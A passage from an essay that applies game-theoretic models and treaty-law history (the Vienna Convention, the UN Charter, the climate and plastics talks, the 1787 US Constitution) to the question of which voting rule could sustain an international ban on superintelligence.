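In their model, countries vote repeatedly on joint projects, and each project works only if every country takes part. Suppose there are five countries, and each gains 4 from a project it favours and loses 5 from one it opposes. Each has a 70% chance of favouring any given project, independently of the others and of its own past votes. If somebody could enforce the results, the best threshold would be three votes out of five, according to the same *h*/(*b* + *h*) formula used for votes that express interests. Each country would then gain an average of about 1.6 per vote, after subtracting its losses from projects it opposed.

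Without enforcement, a country that loses a vote can save 5 by refusing to take part. The others respond by ending cooperation for good, so the country gives up everything it would have gained from later votes. Let *δ* be the value it puts on the next vote compared with today's. A government has a low *δ* if it expects to fall soon or if votes are rare. Adding up all the later votes gives *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times the average gain, so an outvoted country complies only if

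5 ≤ 1.6 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

If *δ* is 0.8, the right-hand side is 6.4 and the country complies, but if *δ* is 0.72, the right-hand side is only 4.1 and the country defects. Majority rule can't last in that case. The best rule that can is unanimity, under which no country has to take part in a project it opposes.

Requiring four out of five votes wouldn't solve the problem, because one country could still lose the vote and save 5 by refusing to comply. The group would also turn down some worthwhile projects, which would lower the average gain slightly, to 1.5, and give the country even less reason to comply. In the model, a supermajority between the best enforceable threshold and unanimity is never the best rule when enforcement is weak.

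This only appears to conflict with the referendum experiments. A voter may accept a large majority as a sign of what the community wants, while a government in the model considers only its own gains and losses. Real governments are probably somewhere in between, since ministers answer to voters.

Payments can make majority rule last longer. With *δ* at 0.72, paying each outvoted country 1 would reduce what it saves by defecting to 4, just below the 4.1 it would lose. But if the payment were 2, a country that favoured a project would do better to vote no and hope to collect the money. The supporters must also keep their promise to pay, which nobody can enforce either.

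Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain among countries with similar preferences, because future cooperation is worth more to them. If an organisation handles both sensitive and technical issues, the best arrangement can be to require unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones, as in much of the EU's work. Their model also predicts that organisations may move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow, but never back. This broadly fits the history of the EU, though a wish for faster decisions could explain it equally well.

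### When there may be no next vote

In this model, a single verdict on superintelligence is close to the worst case for majority rule. If a country would lose 500 instead of 5 from one exceptional decision, and later votes stayed the same, it would comply only if *δ*, the weight it gives the next vote relative to the present one, were at least about 0.997. Few governments care that much about the next vote.

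The threat of lost cooperation also works only if the defector will need the others later. Suppose *δ* is 0.8 and the country would save 5 by defecting, as before, but its government thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence would make the country so powerful that it needed nobody. The expected value of the cooperation it would lose falls from 6.4 to 3.2, which is less than 5, so it defects. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have no reason to defect. Whether a developer obeyed a ban might therefore depend more on how dangerous it thought superintelligence was than on whether the ban had won 55% or 85% of the votes.

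The model fits a vote to ban superintelligence better than a vote to permit it, because a ban works only if every capable state takes part. If the vote permits superintelligence, the builder does not need the losers to take part. They could end trade with the builder, attack its data centres or do nothing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows attacks on projects that break a ban, but opponents who lost a vote to lift that ban would have no such legal right. Some might attack anyway if they believed the alternative was extinction.

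Unanimity might not last either. In the model, a country that votes for a project has no reason to cheat, because the project fails without that country. Maggi and Morelli also consider projects that work without everyone, but they assume that countries that stay out get little or none of the benefit. But a state could vote for a ban on superintelligence, enjoy the safety that came from others' restraint and run a secret program of its own. So even a unanimous ban would need inspections.

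States that would lose less if cooperation broke down are harder to punish. Maggi and Morelli offer the intuition, without proving it, that the best rule states will keep following may sometimes give such states a veto. This would explain the Security Council's vetoes and favour vetoes for the United States and China in a treaty on superintelligence. But a state with a veto would never have to obey a ban it opposed.

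A more promising approach is to offer the losers future benefits that they would give up by leaving. An organisation could vote each year on limits to training, on the sharing of medicines developed with AI and on access to computer chips, so a country that lost one vote would have reasons to keep cooperating. This works only before somebody builds superintelligence, and only if the benefits of membership are large compared with what a developer expects to gain by leaving.

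### Who would object to each rule?

People object more readily to a rule after losing under it. The table lists the losing side's hardest complaint to dismiss in each case.

| Rule | Who would call it unfair | On what ground | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Opponents of building, after a narrow permission | Barely half the voters gambled with everyone's lives | Fairly good for referendums, untested for extinction |
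| Supermajority | A majority that fell short | A minority got its way | Weak |
| Unanimity or consensus | Everyone else, after one objection | One government decided for the world | Moderate on poor results, weak on fairness |
| One vote per state | Large states and developers | States that bear little of the cost imposed it | Good from the seabed talks |
| Votes by population | Small states and rich countries | A few large governments dominate | Indirect |
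| Votes by GDP or computing capacity | Poorer states | Wealth buys control over others' safety | Good for GDP, indirect for computing |
| Votes by stakes | Groups with low official stakes | The estimates decided the result | Mostly theoretical |
| Double majority | The side that won only one count | The other count cancelled its victory | Mostly theoretical |
| Vetoes for developers | States without one | Developers judge their own conduct | Fairly good, but mixed |

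The evidence on supermajorities is limited because the referendum experiments didn't test whether a majority would accept losing when it falls short of a required share. Researchers could easily test this by telling some respondents that 60% of the world wanted a ban but that it failed under a two-thirds rule, and telling others that it passed under a simple majority.

Under unanimity, only a proposal's supporters can lose. The argument from consent explains why each side would want a veto, but it gives neither side a reason to accept the other's veto.

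The surveys suggest that views on weighting votes by population follow national self-interest, but they don't measure how people would react to losing. Indians might well think it fair that India has 17.8% of the votes, while New Zealanders might think it unfair that their country has less than 0.1%. But Tallberg and Verhaegen's results leave open the possibility that officials in New Zealand would accept a small share if they thought the whole procedure was democratic and effective, though no formula can guarantee that.

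Critics have complained about the veto for as long as the UN has existed, and Chesterman (2025) notes in *Untied Nations?* that they often call the Security Council unrepresentative and paralysed by it. The survey by Ghassim and colleagues weakens this objection, since people in countries without a veto were willing to extend the privilege to more countries. But they were choosing how to run the UN in general rather than whether to let the United States or China reject a ban on a technology that might kill them.

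## Who would choose the rule, and by what rule?

Suppose 110 of 193 governments want a treaty that bans superintelligence and 83 don't. The ban passes under a simple majority and fails under a two-thirds rule, so the 110 will argue for the first rule and the 83 for the second. The conference could vote on which rule to use, but somebody would first have to decide how many votes that choice requires. If a simple majority is enough, the 110 choose a simple majority and then pass the ban. If it takes two-thirds, they are 19 votes short of the 129 they need, and the ban fails.

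A vote on the rule would just repeat the vote on the ban. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) shows that this is generally true when voters already know which outcome they want and both votes use the same threshold. Supporters would need a lower threshold only if they lacked the votes to pass the ban, and then they would also lack the votes to lower the threshold.

A vote on the rule needs a rule of its own, which needs another, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, call this an infinite regression. They avoid it by requiring unanimity for the choice of the rules themselves. According to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), Buchanan argued for unanimity only at this level, because only unanimity guarantees that nobody has to live under a political order they rejected. People could then agree unanimously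 to settle everything else by majority.

But a government that would hold out against a ban could just as easily hold out against a rule that made a ban likely.

### Conferences that never agreed on a rule

In the UN climate talks, oil exporters were able to block a voting rule because adopting it required consensus. The 1992 climate treaty required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, and the draft rules included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Carbon Brief describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by American lobbyists, insisted on consensus instead. They expected the conference to start negotiations on stronger limits to emissions, and they wanted to be able to block the result.

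In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around the problem by writing a voting rule into the treaty itself, since amending the treaty takes only a three-quarters majority. However, each government would have had to ratify the amendment, so the new rule might have applied to only some members. The proposal never won enough support, and negotiators stopped discussing it in 2018.

The brackets around the plastics treaty's voting rule date from a similar dispute in Paris in May 2023, when Saudi Arabia refused to go on without them. Bryce recounts in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that the argument took up two of the meeting's five days. Yet the same committee did vote in February 2026, when it couldn't agree on a new chair. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 155 members voted by secret ballot, and a candidate needed 78 votes to win.

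A lawyer who follows the plastics talks told Bryce that the mere possibility of a vote makes governments negotiate seriously, because none of them wants to lose one. Others doubted that voting would have saved the treaty, since outvoted states could leave. Both views are probably right, but governments that like the default have no reason to negotiate seriously if they can prevent a vote. If a conference on superintelligence had to choose its voting rule by consensus, a single government could block voting on the first day.

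### How treaty law stops the regress

International law provides a rule for conferences that haven't agreed on one. Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) says that a conference adopts the text of a treaty by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they decide by the same majority to apply a different rule.

The last part stops the regress, and the lawyers who drafted it disagreed about it. According to the UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), some members wanted a simple majority to be enough to choose the voting rule. Others objected that a bare majority could then vote to let a bare majority adopt the treaty, leaving a large minority unprotected. The Commission chose two-thirds for both votes. It also wanted to spare conferences long debates about procedure, but the later climate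 and plastics talks still had them.

With all 193 states voting, 129 could therefore adopt a ban on superintelligence, and 65 could prevent a switch to simple majority. But adopting a text only settles its wording. Each state must then agree to join, usually by signing and ratifying. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a 129 to 64 vote for the ban would not by itself bind any state. A government might vote for the ban and then fail to win its parliament's approval, or vote against it and join later.

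Signing does immediately bar a state from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until the state makes clear that it won't ratify. A government that signed a ban and then hurried to finish a superintelligence before ratifying would presumably break this rule, unless it had first announced that it wouldn't ratify.

Drafters also need to specify how many ratifications will bring the treaty into force. If they don't, under Article 24 it takes effect only when every state that helped to draw it up and adopt it has consented to be bound. A text that needed a two-thirds vote to pass would then need unanimity among those states to take effect.

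Under treaty law, every state can veto its own obligations but not anyone else's. This partly satisfies Buchanan, because no state has to obey a rule it rejected. But the veto doesn't protect the people of Kenya if Kenya joins a ban and the United States doesn't.

The UN Charter goes further, because states that join the UN accept in advance that others may outvote them. Article 18 lets a simple majority of the General Assembly add new categories to the "important questions" that need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly used this power in the long dispute over whether the People's Republic of China should take over China's seat at the UN. In 1970 it voted 66 to 52 that the change needed two-thirds. It then voted 51 to 49 in favour of the change, which failed because it fell short of that threshold. At least 17 of the governments that supported the higher threshold didn't vote against seating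 Beijing, so they could help keep it out without openly opposing it. A government that didn't want to defend superintelligence in public could help block a ban in the same way, by voting to make it an important question.

The Assembly's resolution would still not be binding, but an amendment to the Charter would bind every member. Under *Chapter XVIII* of the Charter, two-thirds of the members must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it. The United Nations first used this procedure in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council and one other council, and the changes came into force 20 months later. An amendment giving the Assembly power to hold a binding vote on superintelligence could bind as many as 64 states that had rejected the amendment, but any permanent member could block it by refusing to ratify it.

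The exception to the need for new consent is the Security Council, whose decisions on threats to peace already bind all UN members.

### Rules that would survive a vote

Even after governments agree on a rule, they may want to change it. Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could win enough votes under the existing one to replace it.

Suppose ten states have a permission rule and must decide how many yes votes it should take to allow superintelligence. No state is certain how it will vote. Six are eager states, each with a 99% chance of favouring permission, and four are cautious states, each with a 1% chance. Each state cares only about getting the result it wants, and considers an unwanted permission as bad as an unwanted refusal.

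A state's preferred threshold is the smallest number of yes votes at which it would probably be one of them. If exactly four states vote yes, they are almost certainly all among the six eager states, so each eager state has about a two-thirds chance of having voted yes and wants four votes to be enough. If only three vote yes, its chance is just under half, so it wants the proposal to fail. By the same reasoning, the cautious states want to require eight votes.

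| Yes votes needed | Who wants to change the rule | Do they have enough votes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten, to raise it | Yes |
| 4 | The four cautious states, to raise it | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The six eager states, to lower it | Yes |
| 7 | The six to lower it, the four to raise it | No |
| 8 | The six eager states, to lower it | No |
| 9 or 10 | All ten, to lower it | Yes |

Only thresholds of seven and eight votes out of ten are self-stable. A simple majority of six would not last, because the six eager states could use it to make permission easier to obtain.

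Some groups have no self-stable rule. In Barberà and Jackson's example with five voters, two voters can raise the threshold from two votes to three, and the other three can lower it again. If the group rules out any threshold below a simple majority, a self-stable rule always exists, though it may not be simple majority.

They also consider groups that use one threshold for decisions and another for changing that threshold. They prove that deciding by simple majority but requiring unanimity to change the rule is stable for every group. By the Rae-Taylor theorem, any move away from simple majority leaves at least one voter worse off, and that voter will block the change.

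A two-thirds requirement for changing the rule can fail as a safeguard. In a group of eleven eager voters and five cautious ones, the eleven want a threshold below a simple majority, and with 69% of the votes they can adopt it.

Changing a voting threshold must require at least as large a majority as the threshold itself. California used to require two-thirds of local voters to approve local borrowing for schools, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, too little to meet either the old requirement or the new one. Likewise, a treaty that required 85% of the votes to permit superintelligence would give opponents little protection if a simple majority could amend it.

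Requiring unanimity for amendments has a drawback too, because a single state could then keep a bad rule in place. The model also simplifies by giving every voter equal weight, assuming that voters decide independently, and not allowing anyone to leave. In practice, a state that couldn't change a treaty from within might withdraw from it.

### Choosing before anyone knows which side they are on

The best time to agree on a rule is before governments know whether it will help them. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing nothing about their wealth, talents or place in society. Governments can't forget who they are, so Buchanan's version is more useful to them. As The Monkey Cage explains, he wanted people to choose the rules behind a "veil of uncertainty", while they were unsure what position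 they would hold under those rules.

In Barberà and Jackson's model, states all agree that simple majority is the best rule if each has the same chance of favouring permission, even if that chance is 99%. Their agreement depends on that chance being the same for every state.

We can use the same model to find which threshold one state would choose if the other 192 each had a 50% chance of favouring permission.

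| Its own chance of favouring permission | Yes votes it would require, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 174 |
| 30% | 136 |
| 50% | 97 |
| 60% | 78 |
| 90% | 20 |

A state with probability *p* of wanting superintelligence prefers a rule that requires a yes share of about 1 − *p*. A state that is 90% sure it will want superintelligence would let 20 yes votes out of 193 approve it, because even if there were only 20, its own would more likely than not be among them. A state at 60% wants a threshold 19 votes lower than a state at 50%. If wrong approvals are worse than wrong refusals, all of these thresholds should be higher, but states would still disagree about where to set them.

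The United States, with its lead in computing capacity, is probably close to the bottom row today. China is harder to place, since its leader urges caution while its companies try to catch up. Neither government is likely to accept a rule just because it would have looked fair to one that knew nothing about computer chips.

The American and Chinese governments are less sure about the more distant future. The United States will have a new president in 2029, and American politicians already disagree about banning superintelligence. A serious accident could change the views of either government. An American official who is confident that the country should build superintelligence now may be much less confident that the United States will still be ahead of China in ten years. A government that might fall behind has a reason to want a rule that could stop the leader.

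Governments could therefore agree now on a rule that would take effect only later. The longer the delay, the less each of them knows about its future position and the easier it should be to agree. But somebody may build superintelligence before the rule takes effect, which would make the rule useless. Given how quickly AI is improving, ten years seems far too long to wait, but one year might not make the leading powers any less certain of their interests.

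Even an early agreement might not produce a workable rule. Governments that were all equally uncertain might still insist on near-unanimity, like the fearful property owners in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. The outcome would then be the default, which they would also have to agree on.

Governments may want to go back on an early agreement once they learn which side they are on. Barberà and Jackson point out that a rule chosen in complete ignorance will survive only if it is also self-stable when voters know more about their likely preferences, meaning that a vote held under the rule would not replace it. An early agreement would therefore need a strict amendment rule and some way to discourage states from leaving.

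### Nine states out of thirteen

The founders of the United States replaced a unanimity rule even though the states knew their own interests very well. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, an amendment needed the approval of all thirteen state legislatures. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked an amendment that would have let Congress tax imports. Congress authorized the 1787 Philadelphia convention only to revise the Articles, but the delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

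Guerreschi, in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, says that Sam Altman, like him, has suggested this as a model for AI. (Guerreschi writes that state legislatures had to approve the Constitution, but it was actually up to special conventions in each state, which let the reformers bypass legislatures that stood to lose power.)

The founders ignored the rule requiring unanimity, without first winning a unanimous vote to abolish it, and asked each state to join under a new rule. Ratification by nine states would bind only those nine, just as a treaty today binds only the countries that join it.

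New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the US Constitution on 21 June 1788. Virginia, the most populous state, ratified four days later by 89 votes to 79, and New York followed in July by 30 to 27. North Carolina and Rhode Island had not ratified when the new government began work in 1789. Rhode Island did so in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

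This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start a treaty without every state. It also shows that governments can agree without a veil of uncertainty if they have enough to gain. The small states knew they were small and secured equal votes in the Senate. The southern states knew they would gain from counting the people they enslaved, and got three-fifths of them counted towards their seats in the House of Representatives. But the enslaved people had no say in that bargain, and Guerreschi notes that only about one adult in eight could vote. Governments bargaining over superintelligence could also reach a deal at the expense of people who aren't represented.

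The comparison is weakest for states that refuse to join. Rhode Island had about 69,000 people and depended on trade with its neighbours, so the others could go ahead without it, put pressure on it later, and lose little by waiting. The United States and China are more like Virginia and New York, whose refusal might have ruined the union even after nine other states had ratified. But the other states could still have traded with Virginia and tried again if it had stayed out, whereas other countries would have no second chance if the United States stayed out of a ban and built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

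The UN Charter handled this problem by naming states that had to ratify it, an approach the nuclear test ban treaty later tried. The Charter took effect once the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. A ban on superintelligence could take effect after 100 ratifications, including those of the United States and China, so that no other state could block it alone.
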